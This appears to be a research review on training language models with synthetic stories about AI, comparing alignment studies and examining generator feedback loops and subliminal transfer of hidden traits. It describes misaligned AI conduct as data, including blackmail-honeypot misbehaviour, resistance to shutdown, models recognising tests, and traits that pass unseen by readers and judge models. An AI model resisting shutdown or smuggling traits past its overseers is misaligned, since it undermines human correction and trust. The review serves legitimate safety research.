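As OpenAI suggests, documents of either kind may have helped in the chat tests by making alignment more salient, so that the model learned good habits faster in later training. The results from Tice and colleagues offer some support. When told to be helpful, honest and harmless, their finished assistants made misaligned choices in 34% of article questions. Documents about aligned AI throughout training lowered this to 9%, and documents about misaligned AI lowered it about half as much, to 21%.

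But that happened only when the misaligned documents were present from the start. When they were added late, they made the finished assistants worse, as the table shows. OpenAI also added its documents late and found no such harm on most chat tests, so salience can't fully explain the results of both studies.

### Why the results differ

The studies differ in nearly everything that could matter.

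| | Tice and colleagues | Kutasov and colleagues | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content | AI facing the dilemmas in the test questions | Stories based on a constitution, later mixed with documents about it | Part of the same documents as Tice and colleagues |
| Share of fiction | One of several forms | All of the first set, part of the mixture | One of several forms |
| Amount | About 5.5 billion tokens | 14 million, later over 300 million | About 340 million |
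| Stage | Pretraining and midtraining | After pretraining | After pretraining |
| Model | 6.9 billion parameters | Claude base models | About the size of o4-mini |
| Later training | Example conversations and preferred answers, including safety | Generic chats, and harmlessness training in one experiment | Reasoning tasks without safety training |
| Comparison | No documents, or documents about misaligned AI | No documents, or the mixture without stories | No documents, or documents about misaligned AI |
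| Measure | Two-option questions | Honeypots and audits | Questions, chats and agent tasks |

Much of the apparent conflict between Tice and colleagues and OpenAI comes from measuring different things. Both found that the documents helped on the questions they share. The 6.9-billion-parameter models that Tice and colleagues used were too weak for realistic agent tasks, so their study couldn't have found the failure that OpenAI reported. Nor does it show that the documents would have worked on agent tasks in those models.

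Anthropic and OpenAI also both found that documents about well-behaved AI helped on blackmail, though their headline results don't show this agreement. OpenAI adapted its blackmail scenario from Anthropic's, and it was the only chat test on which aligned documents beat misaligned ones.

The results still differ somewhat, since Anthropic's improvements extended to other honeypots and OpenAI's did not extend to most of its tests. The amount of text probably doesn't explain this, because OpenAI used about as many tokens as Anthropic's large mixture and over twenty times as many as Anthropic's first story set. Both companies also added their documents at roughly the same stage.

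Later training is a more plausible explanation. Baines and colleagues trained models on documents about the charter, then tried two ways of teaching them to dispatch trading ships. When the models learned from example answers, the documents increased charter-following by 34% over a control. When they learned by reinforcement learning without written reasoning, the increase was only 8%, and every version came to prefer profit. Models that reasoned first sometimes quoted the charter word for word but still hired the cheapest crew. OpenAI's maths and coding rewards might have similarly weakened the effect of its documents, although those rewards didn't favour profit over a rule.

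Later training also mattered in another way for Minder and colleagues. The first-person comments in their pretraining text improved conduct much less when the later example conversations didn't match the character in the comments. They call the necessary link "persona binding". On this account, a model may learn from stories how a good AI behaves without treating that AI as itself. Kutasov and colleagues saw signs of this gap when their models gave different answers about what Claude believes and what they themselves believe. Generic chats from Anthropic may form this link better than maths problems do, but nobody has tested that directly.

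When the text was added to training could still explain why both companies' results fall short of what is possible. Minder and colleagues trained models on the same comments, either throughout pretraining or only near the end. Only models that saw the comments throughout pretraining made better choices in unfamiliar moral dilemmas. Their advantage over models that saw them late was about 4 percentage points at 1.7 billion parameters and 19 points at 3 billion, though the larger models also trained on five times as much text. Adding the comments late was enough to make models resist jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around safety training. The best stage may therefore depend on the kind of conduct being taught.

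Tice and colleagues also found that using the documents throughout training produced better finished assistants than using them in midtraining alone, but the model trained on them throughout had seen eleven times as many. The short final stage did nearly as well with only 500 million tokens, so a simple rule about starting early is hard to defend.

The content of the corpora is the explanation that matters most to a builder, but these studies provide little evidence about it. Anthropic's text explained a whole character, while the reused documents dealt with one dilemma at a time. That could account for the wider improvement, but the companies' models and later training also differ. Selection may also have contributed, because Kutasov and colleagues tried many versions of their data while watching the honeypot scores, and the best score among many versions will be partly due to luck. Anthropic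 could separate these explanations by running the public documents from Tice and colleagues through its own training and tests.

Newer work has better controls but doesn't use stories. In September 2026, Baines and colleagues used models of up to 110 billion parameters and trained their control models on the same number of tokens of unrelated text. Changing the mix of later examples affected conduct more than even large changes in the number of document tokens. A 4-billion-parameter model showed no effect at any amount they tried, so a corpus that fails a test on a very small model may still be useful.

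### A design that isolates the stories

To learn whether stories about AI do something that other text can't, a builder needs several comparison corpora. Each one should keep most features of the target stories and remove one. The harbour story would appear in them like this:

| Corpus | The harbour version | What it would mean if this worked as well as the target |
|---|---|---|
| Target stories | The AI admits the double booking | – |
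| Ordinary text | No harbour, only web text | Extra training is enough |
| Neutral stories | The AI keeps the register through a busy winter, and nothing tempts it | Any story about a competent AI is enough |
| Stories about good humans | A human registrar makes the mistake and admits it | The character needn't be an AI |
| Essays | An essay explains why an AI should admit such a mistake | The plot adds nothing |
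| Shuffled endings | The AI makes the mistake, and the ending comes from a story about privacy | The choice needn't fit the situation |
| Bad endings | The AI alters the register and the clerk takes the blame | Raising the subject is enough |

The essays should give the same reasons as the stories, or the test will compare reasons as well as forms. The essays will also be shorter, so they will repeat each principle more often in the same number of tokens. If a story has 2,000 words and an essay has 500, the essays will present each principle four times as often. The builder can do two separate training runs on essays, one with as many tokens as the stories and one with as many documents, using ordinary text to make up the missing tokens in the second.

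Shuffling the endings takes some preparation, because a story whose characters change halfway through is odd in ways unrelated to integrity. The generator can write each story in two parts, split just before the decision, with placeholders for the names. A program then swaps the second parts between stories with the same setting and fills in matching names. The shuffled corpus contains almost exactly the same words as the original, including all the good conduct, but the AI's choice is no longer a response to the temptation earlier in the story.

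In an invented example, the misalignment rate is 40% after training on ordinary text, 37% with neutral stories, 30% with stories about good humans, 22% with essays and 20% with the target stories. The rate is 17 points lower with the target stories than with the neutral ones, so good conduct clearly matters. Stories about good humans achieve half of the 20-point improvement, so the other half depends on the character being an AI. Essays do nearly as well as the target stories and are easier to write and check, so the builder should probably produce essays instead. If shuffled endings gave 21%, the model would seem to be responding to the general theme of good AI rather than to the decisions.

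Earlier work has used parts of this design. *Story Imprinting* compared its scenes of harmful advice with a set of harmless scenes, and Lowet and Kurzeja wrote a comparison corpus about careful practical work. Tice and colleagues used aligned and misaligned documents, which is a version of comparing good and bad endings.

The full design needs seven corpora with three runs each, so the builder has to train 21 models. At the prices Tice and colleagues report, pretraining all of them from scratch would cost about $735,000. Starting from one shared base model would cost roughly $6,600 for all 21, before any preference training, because each model would need only a final stage of 1 billion tokens and about 4 billion tokens of assistant training, less than 1% of a full run. This approach would miss effects that appear only when the corpus is inserted early, and the model would be too small for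 the agent tests. GLM-4.5-Air, the largest model that Baines and colleagues used, would suit those tests better but would cost more.

A builder needs to test each model on about 900 separate scenarios to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the misconduct rate from 20% to 15% at the usual 5% significance level. Running one blackmail scenario 900 times would measure conduct in that scenario precisely but provide little evidence about conduct in others. The honeypot average that Kutasov and colleagues use covers only three kinds of misconduct, which is one reason they also ran broader audits.

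A model may also behave well because it recognises a test. OpenAI warns that documents about alignment could make models better at recognising tests, and any corpus that mentions AI dilemmas carries the same risk. Where a model writes out its reasoning, the builder can count how often it mentions being tested and compare the corpora on that count. Some scenarios should look like routine work, such as a spreadsheet with an embarrassing error, rather than a test of character.

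The last check is to train the finished models a little further on examples that reward the wrong choice. In the trading-ship experiment, a few such examples undid the effect of the charter documents. If the target stories and the essays give equal rates at first, but it takes more of these examples to undo the effect of the stories, the builder has a reason to pay for the stories.

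## How a generator's picture of itself reaches its successors

Comparing matched models shows whether a corpus changes conduct, but not whose idea of good conduct the corpus contains. A prompt leaves much of a story for the generator to fill in. An assistant model that writes about a good AI may base the character partly on itself. A successor trained on these stories learns from that character and may write the next corpus.

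### The loop

The prompt for the harbour story says that the AI admits its mistake, but not how the AI talks about itself. Two generators could follow it and write quite different characters:

| Trait | One generator's AI | Another generator's AI |
|---|---|---|
| Deference | Asks permission before it warns the second boat | Warns the boat, then tells the harbourmaster |
| Hedging | Says it may have misread an entry | Says which week it misread |
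| Feelings | Says it has none | Says it was ashamed |
| Shutdown | Thanks the harbourmaster for switching it off | Accepts the decision but says it disagrees |

A reader can see all of these traits on the page. A judge model would probably pass both versions, because neither AI lies or takes power. The traits could then spread in six steps:

1. The generator fills the gaps in the prompt with its own habits and its own idea of a good AI.
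2. A fresh copy of the same model rewrites the draft, which moves it closer to that idea.
3. Another copy scores the story and passes it.
4. A successor trains on the stories and comes to expect AI characters to behave this way.
5. Assistant training turns some of those expectations into the successor's own character.
6. The successor writes the next corpus.

The process is circular. If the generator has a mistaken idea of goodness, the rewriter and the judge share it and are unlikely to correct it. In Anthropic's pipeline, where Claude takes all three roles, the constitution is a standard from outside the loop, but Claude decides what it implies for each document. Researchers have mostly tested the steps one at a time, so the evidence for the whole loop is indirect.

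### How a model acquires a character

The fourth and fifth steps depend on the persona view, which Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) develop in detail in *The Persona Selection Model*. They treat each training example as evidence about the assistant, so training makes the assistant more like the sort of character who would have given that answer. This would explain why a model trained to write insecure code can start to express a wish to harm people. It would also explain why this doesn't happen when the user's messages in the training examples explicitly ask for insecure code, since someone who writes bad code on request is only following instructions.

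A model can learn a character's behaviour from descriptions as well as from examples. In one experiment that Marks and colleagues cite, researchers trained a model on many versions of the statement that an assistant called Pangolin responds in German. When they told the model to answer as Pangolin, it used German, although it had never trained on a German reply. Fiction about AI also seems to influence how models behave. When given the start of a private thought about its "secret goal", Claude Opus 4 continued with a plan to make paperclips, a standard example in writing about dangerous AI.

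Marks and colleagues also describe how the loop can run without a story corpus. Text about earlier chatbots enters the pretraining data of later models, which may gradually build a shared concept of what an AI assistant is like. They are unsure how much of an assistant's behaviour the persona view explains, and they think it could explain less as developers expand the later stages of training.

### What the generator puts into the story

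Marks and colleagues have some evidence that an assistant's own preferences can affect a story, even though most of it is in other people's voices. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a user's message that asked for an easy probability problem if a coin landed heads and a program for poisoning a city's water supply if it landed tails. The message was cut off just before the result, and Claude continued it with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across 50 versions of the test, Claude favoured the result that led to its preferred task, while its base model usually stayed near 50%.

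In fiction, models differ in their narrative choices as well as their prose style. *StoryScope* (Russell, Rajendhran and colleagues, 2026) compared 61,608 stories written by human authors and five models from the same 10,272 prompts. It described each story by its narrative choices, such as what drives the plot and how much the narrator explains, and left out features of style. From these descriptions, a program scored 68.4% at identifying which of the six sources wrote a story, where random guessing would score about 17%. Claude's plots escalated little, for example, and GPT's often depended on gossip. As a group, the models over-explained their themes and made their protagonists' choices less morally ambiguous than human authors did.

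The study didn't examine the part of the loop that matters most here, whether the AI characters in a model's stories resemble the model. A builder could test this by asking several generators about shutdown, feelings and obedience, then having each write a few hundred stories that raise the same subjects. If the generator whose answers most oppose shutdown also writes the AI characters who most oppose it, the stories partly reflect the generator's picture of itself.

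Some training text is designed to have the generator describe itself. For their first-person comments, Minder and colleagues tell the generator to "write from your own perspective", using "I", "my" and "me". The generator has to work from a written charter, but on matters the charter doesn't cover, its own attitudes go directly into the future assistant's voice.

### Whether a model favours its own writing

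If judges favour text by models like themselves, the screen will strengthen the generator's habits. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024) found that three models could pick out their own text more than half the time, and that a model's preference for its own text rose in proportion to its ability to recognise it. But *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) argues that early studies mixed up bias and quality, since a strong model may prefer its own answers to a weak model's because they are better.

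Later studies separate the two, with mixed results. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), every judge of a set of medical answers ranked its own answer higher than outside judges ranked it. Removing the rubric didn't weaken the effect, and telling the judges which model wrote each answer reduced it by only about 8%, so hiding the names offers little protection. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) found no preference for a judge's own family in any of three model families, after subtracting human ratings and the average of the outside judges. In *CAREBench* (2026), which has the task closest to screening stories, judges decided whether responses were acceptable on child-safety grounds and showed no strong tendency to favour their own families.

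*MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026), which studied judges of images and text, found an older model that tended to favour its own successors, so keeping an old judge doesn't guarantee an independent one. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) found stronger self-preference in models that more confidently misidentified themselves as Claude. A model's bias may therefore depend partly on which model it identifies itself as, as well as on familiar wording.

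A judge can also miss the same problems as the generator, even if it doesn't favour the generator's writing. The preference model that did badly at filtering honeypot transcripts may be an example, since Kutasov and colleagues describe it as similar to Claude.

### What the successor takes on

Training a model on its own self-descriptions can change its character. In *Open Character Training*, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) first trained small assistants to follow short constitutions for characters such as "loving" or "nonchalant". Each assistant then wrote 10,000 reflections on itself, including encyclopedia-style biographies, and held 2,000 conversations with a copy of itself. The researchers trained it on this text to teach it details the constitution left out, which strengthened its character. One nonchalant Llama model wrote that its name was short for "Low-key Language Assistant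 Meta AI". The researchers wanted the assistants to invent such details, but in a story corpus the same process could add traits that nobody chose.

A model that learns one visible trait can acquire others along with it. *Consciousness Cluster* reports that models which claim to be conscious also tend to hold that they should be protected from shutdown, surveillance and manipulation. If the same is true of models trained on fiction, a generator that gives its AI characters moving speeches about their inner lives could make a successor less willing to be switched off, even if no character in the stories resists shutdown.

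The successor might instead learn the portrait only as a fact about somebody else. After training models on documents about the constitution, Kutasov and colleagues asked them open-ended questions phrased as either "what does Claude think" or "what do you think". The models answered the two versions differently, which the researchers interpret as a sign that a model hasn't fully adopted the Claude character. The gap remained when the later chat training included high-quality answers in line with the constitution, and the researchers found it even in Claude Opus 4.5.

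A successor may describe the good AI in the stories accurately and still act differently, so tests should cover its conduct as well as its answers to both forms of the question. The wording of the story prompt may also matter, because a generator asked to write about Claude could draw on a different character from one asked to write about itself.

Models sometimes identify themselves as another company's model, which shows that self-descriptions can move between models. In *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash typically answered that it was Claude when asked which version of Claude it was. *STEMMA* (2026) found that models which named the wrong maker mostly named Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. But leading questions can produce such answers, and models can learn the names from web pages that people wrote.

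Evidence about values is weaker. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) found that the values models express became more concentrated over successive GPT, Qwen and Llama releases. Model size, data and training methods all changed between releases, so the study can't show that later models inherited their values from earlier ones.

### A toy calculation

Suppose a builder worries about needless deference, and measures how often a model asks permission for something it's already allowed to do. Let *d* be the deviation, the measured rate minus the rate the standard calls for. A simple model of the loop is:

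*d* in the next generation = *g* × *d* + *b*

Here *g* is the share of the generator's deviation that reaches the successor after screening and all later training. The other number, *b*, is the deviation each round adds even if the generator has none, for example because the rubric rewards politeness. The table starts with a generator that has no deviation and sets *b* at 0.05.

| Generation | Deviation if *g* = 0.8 | Deviation if *g* = 1.1 |
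|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.050 | 0.050 |
| 2 | 0.090 | 0.105 |
| 3 | 0.122 | 0.166 |
| 5 | 0.168 | 0.305 |
| 10 | 0.223 | 0.797 |

If *g* is 0.8, the deviation settles at *b* ÷ (1 − *g*) = 0.25. If *g* is above 1, the deviation keeps growing until something outside the formula stops it, since a rate can't exceed 100%. The two cases look much alike for the first two generations, which is when a builder would most like to tell them apart.

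A biased screen alone can push *g* above 1. Suppose 10% of a generator's stories show needless deference, and a strict judge is one and a half times as likely to pass those stories as the others. Those stories then make up 14.3% of the corpus. If the successor writes them at that rate and the same judge screens its output, the share rises to 20%, and to 27% in the generation after that.

To estimate *g* and *b*, a builder can prepare three generators with deviations of 0, 0.2 and 0.4, have each write a corpus from the same prompts, and train a copy of the same base model on each corpus. If the resulting successors have deviations of 0.05, 0.21 and 0.37, plotting these against the generators' deviations gives a line with slope *g* = 0.8 and intercept *b* = 0.05. If the results vary between runs with a standard deviation of 0.03, one run per generator gives a 95% interval for *g* of about 0.59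 to 1.01, which doesn't rule out growth. Four runs per generator narrow it to about 0.70 to 0.90.

The formula also assumes that *g* and *b* stay the same, which a longer chain can check. *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) used such chains, run for ten generations, to study language. Each generation was a fresh copy of the same base model trained on text from the previous model, so only the text could carry a change forward. One measure, how systematically the form of sentences follows their meaning, rose until the third generation and then fell to well below its peak by the tenth. A builder who extrapolated from the first three generations would have wrongly predicted a further rise. Values may behave differently, but the same design would work for studying deference or attitudes to shutdown.

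### Does the loop preserve good character or errors?

Supporters of the loop can point out that some of the traits developers want are rare in human writing. Marks and colleagues mention comfort with being switched off or modified, uncertainty about one's own nature, and the ability to work with many copies of oneself. Human fiction won't teach these traits well, so somebody has to write examples, and a model that already has the traits may be a good author. A successor with a firmer grasp of them could write better ones. Anthropic's advice chats also worked far better once Claude had rewritten its own answers, so a reviewer that shares a model's outlook can still correct its drafts.

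The case against the loop is that it misses errors that neither the writer nor the reviewer regards as errors. If every generation rates asking permission as admirable, no rewrite will remove the habit, and the tests may reward it. The AI in the harbour could then wait for permission from a sleeping harbourmaster while a boat drifts onto the rocks.

Each view is probably right about some traits. Each trait has its own *g*, which is likely to be low when the constitution clearly forbids the deviation and higher when the constitution doesn't cover it. Dishonesty should therefore be easier to keep out than a tiresome way of being honest.

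A good first corpus may not protect later generations for long. In the toy calculation with *g* at 0.8, generators that start with deviations of 0 and 0.6 both end up at 0.25. Guo and colleagues describe a similar mathematical result for idealised learners who update their beliefs by the rules of probability. When each learns from the one before, their beliefs end up matching what they expected before they saw any data. A story corpus would likewise return to the base model's expectations about AI. *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning* (2024) warns that neural networks are far from such ideal learners, so the result suggests a risk but can't predict the outcome.

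### Remedies

Using generators and judges from other companies can dilute one model's picture of itself, but these models may be less independent than their names suggest. Russell and colleagues found that stories by all five models clustered together, apart from the human ones, and *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites evidence that judges favour models that function similarly to themselves. Before choosing an outside judge, a builder can show it pairs of stories that differ in only one trait, such as hedging, and check whether its preference differs from the original judge's. A base model hasn't learned an assistant's habits in training, but Anthropic's prompt for its first stories presents them as Claude's work, so the base model may imitate whatever picture of Claude it has.

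Including stories that people wrote without AI help limits the drift from one generation to the next. Suppose these stories have no deviation, make up 20% of the corpus, and reduce both *g* and *b* by a fifth. The deviation then settles at 0.11 instead of 0.25. If *g* starts at 1.1, the same share lowers it to 0.88, and the deviation settles at 0.33 instead of growing. *A Criminology of Machines* (2025) makes the related argument that models drift further as the human share of their training text falls. But human authors have their own clichés about AI, so they need a brief too. For a corpus of 12,000 stories, a 20% share means 2,400 new ones. If that is too expensive, a few hundred can still serve as examples for the judge.

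A fixed written standard also limits drift. Maiya and colleagues ranked about 150 traits by how much their assistants preferred to express them. The average correlation between three different models' rankings rose from 0.44 before training to 0.87 after training on the same constitutions. Part of that agreement may come from the models' shared teacher, which also judged the results. A standard can't prevent drift in matters it doesn't mention, and if a model helps to revise the standard, the standard can drift too.

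Builders can look for the remaining drift by comparing model generations. The test of preferred traits that Maiya and colleagues used would suit this because it covers many traits nobody thought to put in a constitution. The questions and the judge must stay the same across generations, since a new judge that shares the new model's habits could hide the change. People should also read a sample of answers from the oldest and newest models without knowing which is which. If the newer model apologises more or talks more about its feelings, builders can look for the same habit in the stories and rewrite the prompt before generating the next corpus.

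## Hidden traits carried in harmless-looking text

In subliminal learning, a model picks up a trait from training text that never mentions it, so a person reading the stories can't spot the trait as they could spot a needlessly deferential AI. Researchers have demonstrated this mostly with lists of numbers and sometimes with ordinary prose, so anyone building a story dataset has to judge how far the results apply to fiction.

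### The first experiment

Cloud and colleagues reported the effect in 2025. They told one copy of a model, the teacher, that it loved owls in its system prompt, an instruction that precedes the conversation. The teacher then continued lists of random-looking numbers, and a filter discarded any answer that referred to the trait. The researchers finetuned another copy, the student, on the remaining lists. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026) reports that the student chose the owl as its favourite animal 48 percentage points more often than the original model, although it had never received that prompt. Teachers trained to misbehave also passed on misconduct through numbers.

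Training on numbers alone could change a model's favourite animal, so these studies also train a control student on lists that the same model wrote without the instruction. Another control tests whether particular numbers carry the trait regardless of their order. When Cloud and colleagues shuffled the numbers across answers, the student picked up much less of the trait. This may not hold for every model. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) replaced a teacher's numbers with random ones that matched only how often the teacher began a list with each number. In some small models, these lists still produced 40% to 92% of the effect.

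### Why a shared starting model matters

Cloud and colleagues mostly failed to transfer traits between models with different starting parameters. They also proved a theorem that helps to explain why a shared start matters. Let Δ_T be the change in parameters that gave the teacher its trait, and Δ_S the change in the student after one very small training step on the teacher's output. If both began with the same parameters, then under suitable conditions:

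Δ_S · Δ_T ≥ 0

The product is positive when the two changes point in broadly the same direction. The step therefore can't move the student away from the teacher, whatever the text is about.

An imaginary model with only two parameters, *a* and *b*, shows how this works. It outputs the number *a* + *b*, and its fondness for owls is *b*. Raising the teacher's *b* by 1 makes it fonder of owls and also raises its output by 1. The student trains only on the teacher's output. Because *a* and *b* affect the output equally, training raises each of the student's parameters by 0.5, so the student gains half of the teacher's extra fondness for owls.

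A student with a different start might produce its numbers from *a* − *b*. Training on the same lists would then raise *a* by 0.5 and lower *b* by 0.5, which would weaken the student's preference for owls.

The theorem covers one tiny training step and a teacher whose parameters differ slightly from the student's. Real training takes many larger steps, and a teacher that has only been given an instruction about owls has the same parameters as the student. The theorem helps explain the effect, but it doesn't show how strong the effect will be or guarantee that the student will acquire the trait.

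Tang and colleagues used small open base models, mainly from the Pythia family, to test how much the shared start matters. They finetuned teachers to prefer an animal, had them write numbers, and counted the runs in which a student preferred that animal more strongly than every control student did.

| Teacher and student | Runs above every control | Median gain in those runs |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
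| Same starting parameters, training text in a different order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting parameters and order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different designs (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 points |

All four success rates were well above chance, so the effect doesn't require a shared start, though a shared start makes it much stronger. The typical gain can also be misleading, because one student with a different start gained 61 points. Many of the largest gains between different Pythia models came after long training that also made the students worse at predicting ordinary text.

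### What the student learns

As a model processes text, each layer's intermediate results are long lists of numbers called activations. A steering vector is a fixed list of numbers that shifts the model's behaviour towards some trait when added to the activations. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) argue in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* that the student mainly learns such a vector.

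They first measured how an instruction to love an animal shifted the teacher's activations on average. When they removed this shift but kept the instruction, the teacher's numbers passed almost none of the preference to the student. When they removed the instruction and added the shift, the numbers did pass it on. Training had produced a similar shift in the student, and undoing it removed more than half of the student's new preference.

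This account could explain why some traits don't transfer. For four of the 16 animals in one test, including raccoons and giraffes, adding the vector never made the model name the animal, and subliminal learning failed for the same four. The account could also explain why a shared starting point matters, since another model may represent the same animal with a different vector. Blank and colleagues acknowledge that the vector doesn't explain the whole effect.

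In *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning*, Schrodi, Kempf and colleagues instead studied which parts of the text carry the signal. They traced it to divergence tokens, the points where teachers with different traits would predict different next tokens. These made up only about 5% to 18% of the tokens. The two accounts are compatible, because divergence tokens could be what teaches the student the vector.

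### Whether the effect depends on cheap finetuning

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, argue that subliminal learning is a side effect of LoRA, a finetuning method used in many experiments. LoRA takes little compute and leaves a model's original parameters unchanged. It trains pairs of small matrices and adds each pair's product to one of the model's large matrices. The rank of the small matrices limits how many independent directions the change can take.

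They worked mainly with two open assistants, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma 3 4B, and trained students on 10,000 number lists at a range of ranks. With Qwen, transfer was strongest at rank 8 for cats and rank 64 for owls, eagles and wolves. It weakened at lower and higher ranks and disappeared when they trained all the parameters. There was no transfer for dolphins at any rank.

The effect also depended on the system prompt. The original Qwen model named wolves in 8.9% of its answers. A student trained with Qwen's standard system prompt named them in 50.4% of its answers when tested with that prompt, but only 12.9% when tested without a system prompt.

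These results show that the effect is fragile, but LoRA isn't its only cause. Tang and colleagues produced it while training all the parameters of a 160-million-parameter model. In later tests on Qwen2.5-7B, with a suitable learning rate for each LoRA rank and up to a million examples, the effect appeared at every rank and with full training. Full training needed far more distinct examples, and repeating a small set didn't substitute for them. The dispute matters for story corpora because developers often update all of a model's parameters during midtraining.

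### Related traits and skills

A student may acquire a trait close to the teacher's instead of the same one. Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, gave teachers preferences for particular cities, animals or colours and measured how much more likely each possible answer became in the student. In 678 of 900 cases, another answer's probability rose more than that of the teacher's favourite. For instance, a teacher that preferred emerald could make the student's probability of answering "green" rise more than its probability of answering "emerald".

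The student may also acquire an interest in a subject without the teacher's attitude to it. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) trained students on number lists and studied how they represented and helped to generate images. The images shifted towards the teacher's animal, largely regardless of whether the teacher loved or hated it. But Blank and colleagues note that a student trained to love cats never names the cat as its least favourite animal, so attitudes seem to transfer in at least some settings.

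Skills can transfer too. *Beyond Owls* (2026) taught a teacher to count letters and had it answer ordinary instructions. A student trained on those answers became better at counting letters.

If stories can carry traits in the same way, a generator that resents being switched off might make its successor preoccupied with shutdown or distrustful of supervisors. A test for resentment alone could miss either of these traits.

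### From numbers to prose

Gisler and colleagues tested whether wording can carry a trait when the content stays the same. They wrote 1,000 sentences on subjects such as microscopes and had teacher models with a favourite animal paraphrase them as faithfully as possible. A judge model discarded inaccurate paraphrases, and a filter removed words related to the animal. Training on 10,000 of the remaining paraphrases raised the student model's preference for dolphins by 19.1 percentage points and for eagles by 11.1. The gains for elephants and wolves were under 3 points, and the result for owls wasn't statistically clear.

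The dolphin-loving teacher then paraphrased sentences that insulted dolphins, and the student's preference for dolphins still rose by 18.1 points. When a teacher without the instruction paraphrased the same insults, it made no clear difference to the student's preference.

A story in which an AI willingly accepts shutdown might therefore carry its generator's dislike of shutdown. But paraphrasing is a mechanical task, and Gisler and colleagues warn that opposing content might block transfer if it put more pressure on the student model's preferences. Stories that explain why the AI accepts shutdown may put more pressure on those preferences than a list of insults does.

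Prose may also carry traits between unrelated models. Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) report in *Phantom Transfer* an effect that worked regardless of which model wrote the text and which was trained on it. The effect survived 11 defences applied to the data, including paraphrasing by another model. A commenter on *Subliminal Learning Across Models* objected that such text still contains faint associations with its target, and proposed calling this "subtle generalization". The distinction matters because a judge model from another family might learn to notice faint associations, but may be unable to detect a signal that depends on the generator's own parameters.

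### What remains uncertain for stories

None of these experiments used fiction to carry a trait, and none pretrained a student on a teacher's text.

| | What experiments have shown | What a story builder has to infer |
|---|---|---|
| Kind of text | Numbers, code, maths reasoning, paraphrases and short answers can carry traits | Whether stories can |
| Stage of training | Finetuning after pretraining can transfer traits | Whether midtraining does, and whether traits survive assistant training |
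| Parameters trained | LoRA works in several models, and full training works in some tests | Whether the effect appears when a developer fully trains a large model on stories |
| Kind of trait | Preferences pass through prose, and misconduct through numbers | Whether attitudes to oversight pass through prose |

The tests by Nief and colleagues suggest that the risk from stories could be lower. Stories have no system prompt or chat format, while the finished assistant answers in chats. If a hidden trait appears only in contexts like those used in training, it may rarely affect the assistant. But a corpus of 30 million tokens gives a student model far more text to learn from than 10,000 short lists of numbers.

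### Why reading the stories can't settle the matter

The signal consists of small differences in probability, spread over thousands of stories. Suppose a generator with a hidden trait describes the sea as "grey" in 52% of stories and "dull" in the rest, while the same generator without the trait uses each word half the time. Either word is natural, so no single story looks suspicious. Across 12,000 stories, "grey" appears about 6,240 times instead of the expected 6,000, a difference of more than four standard deviations.

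A statistician could detect that difference, but only if they knew which word to count and had a second corpus from the generator without the trait. Training can respond to thousands of such differences at once, without anyone identifying them. Gisler and colleagues compared word counts and found that "wave" appeared five times in the dolphin-loving teacher's paraphrases and once in the comparison set. Each use suited its sentence.

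Judge models and human readers both have difficulty detecting a hidden trait, because stories with and without it can have the same meaning. If they find nothing wrong with the stories, that is poor evidence that the corpus carries no hidden trait.

### Changing who writes the stories

Using a generator from another family has the best experimental support, because transfer between unrelated models is usually much weaker. But the builder should check which base model the generator came from, because different companies often build their assistants on the same open base model. The generator and the trained model also share a starting point when a developer uses its assistant to write stories and then trains that assistant's base model on them. Tice and colleagues avoided this by pretraining their models from scratch. An unrelated generator can still pass on traits through faint associations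 in the prose.

Having an unrelated model rewrite each story is less dependable. A light edit that replaces 10% of the tokens leaves the other 90% as the generator wrote them. The paraphrasing experiments also show that a rewriter can add its own traits, so drafting with an unrelated model and refining with one that shares the successor's starting point could reintroduce the problem. If the builder uses both models, the unrelated one should write the final version in full.

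Mixing several generators mostly suppressed the effect in tests by Schrodi and colleagues. Mixing probably helps less when the generators share a base model.

They also found that paraphrasing the prompts in the training data mostly suppressed the effect, but *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) found that traits still transferred in many configurations. The paper's remedy, liminal training, changes how the student model learns from the data. It reduced transfer while preserving much of what the data was meant to teach.

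Gisler and colleagues suggest that testing the generator itself may help when reading its text doesn't reveal a hidden trait. But the test can't show exactly what the generator will pass on. Tang and colleagues trained teacher models on documents that expressed a preference in different ways, and teachers with similar preferences sometimes passed them on to very different degrees. The students in that experiment learned from the teacher's probabilities instead of its text. *Measuring subliminal trait transfer with confusion matrices* notes that researchers still can't reliably predict which traits will transfer.

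### Searching for a trait nobody has named

Builders can test a generator or student only for traits they think of. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (Hu, Koyejo and Potts, 2026) presents SALVE, a method for recovering an unknown trait from the dataset. SALVE searches for a system prompt that would make the original model likely to produce the data. It first finds an unreadable prompt made of numbers, then has the model put it into words and keeps the wording that best predicts the data.

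SALVE identified the right animal in 18 of 20 attempts on number lists from four teacher models that each preferred a particular animal. It also recovered traits from data that had no visible effect on a student model. It hasn't been shown to work on stories, where the best prompt would probably describe what the builder openly asked for, such as honest AI characters, rather than a hidden trait.

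Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Defence Against the Dark Arts of Distillation*, compare several student models. One teacher model writes datasets for different tasks, and the researchers train a separate copy of the same base model on each dataset. They then look for a parameter change that is similar in every copy, since a hidden trait should appear in all the copies while the skills vary by task. Exaggerating this change can make a student mention the trait in answers about other subjects, revealing what the trait is.

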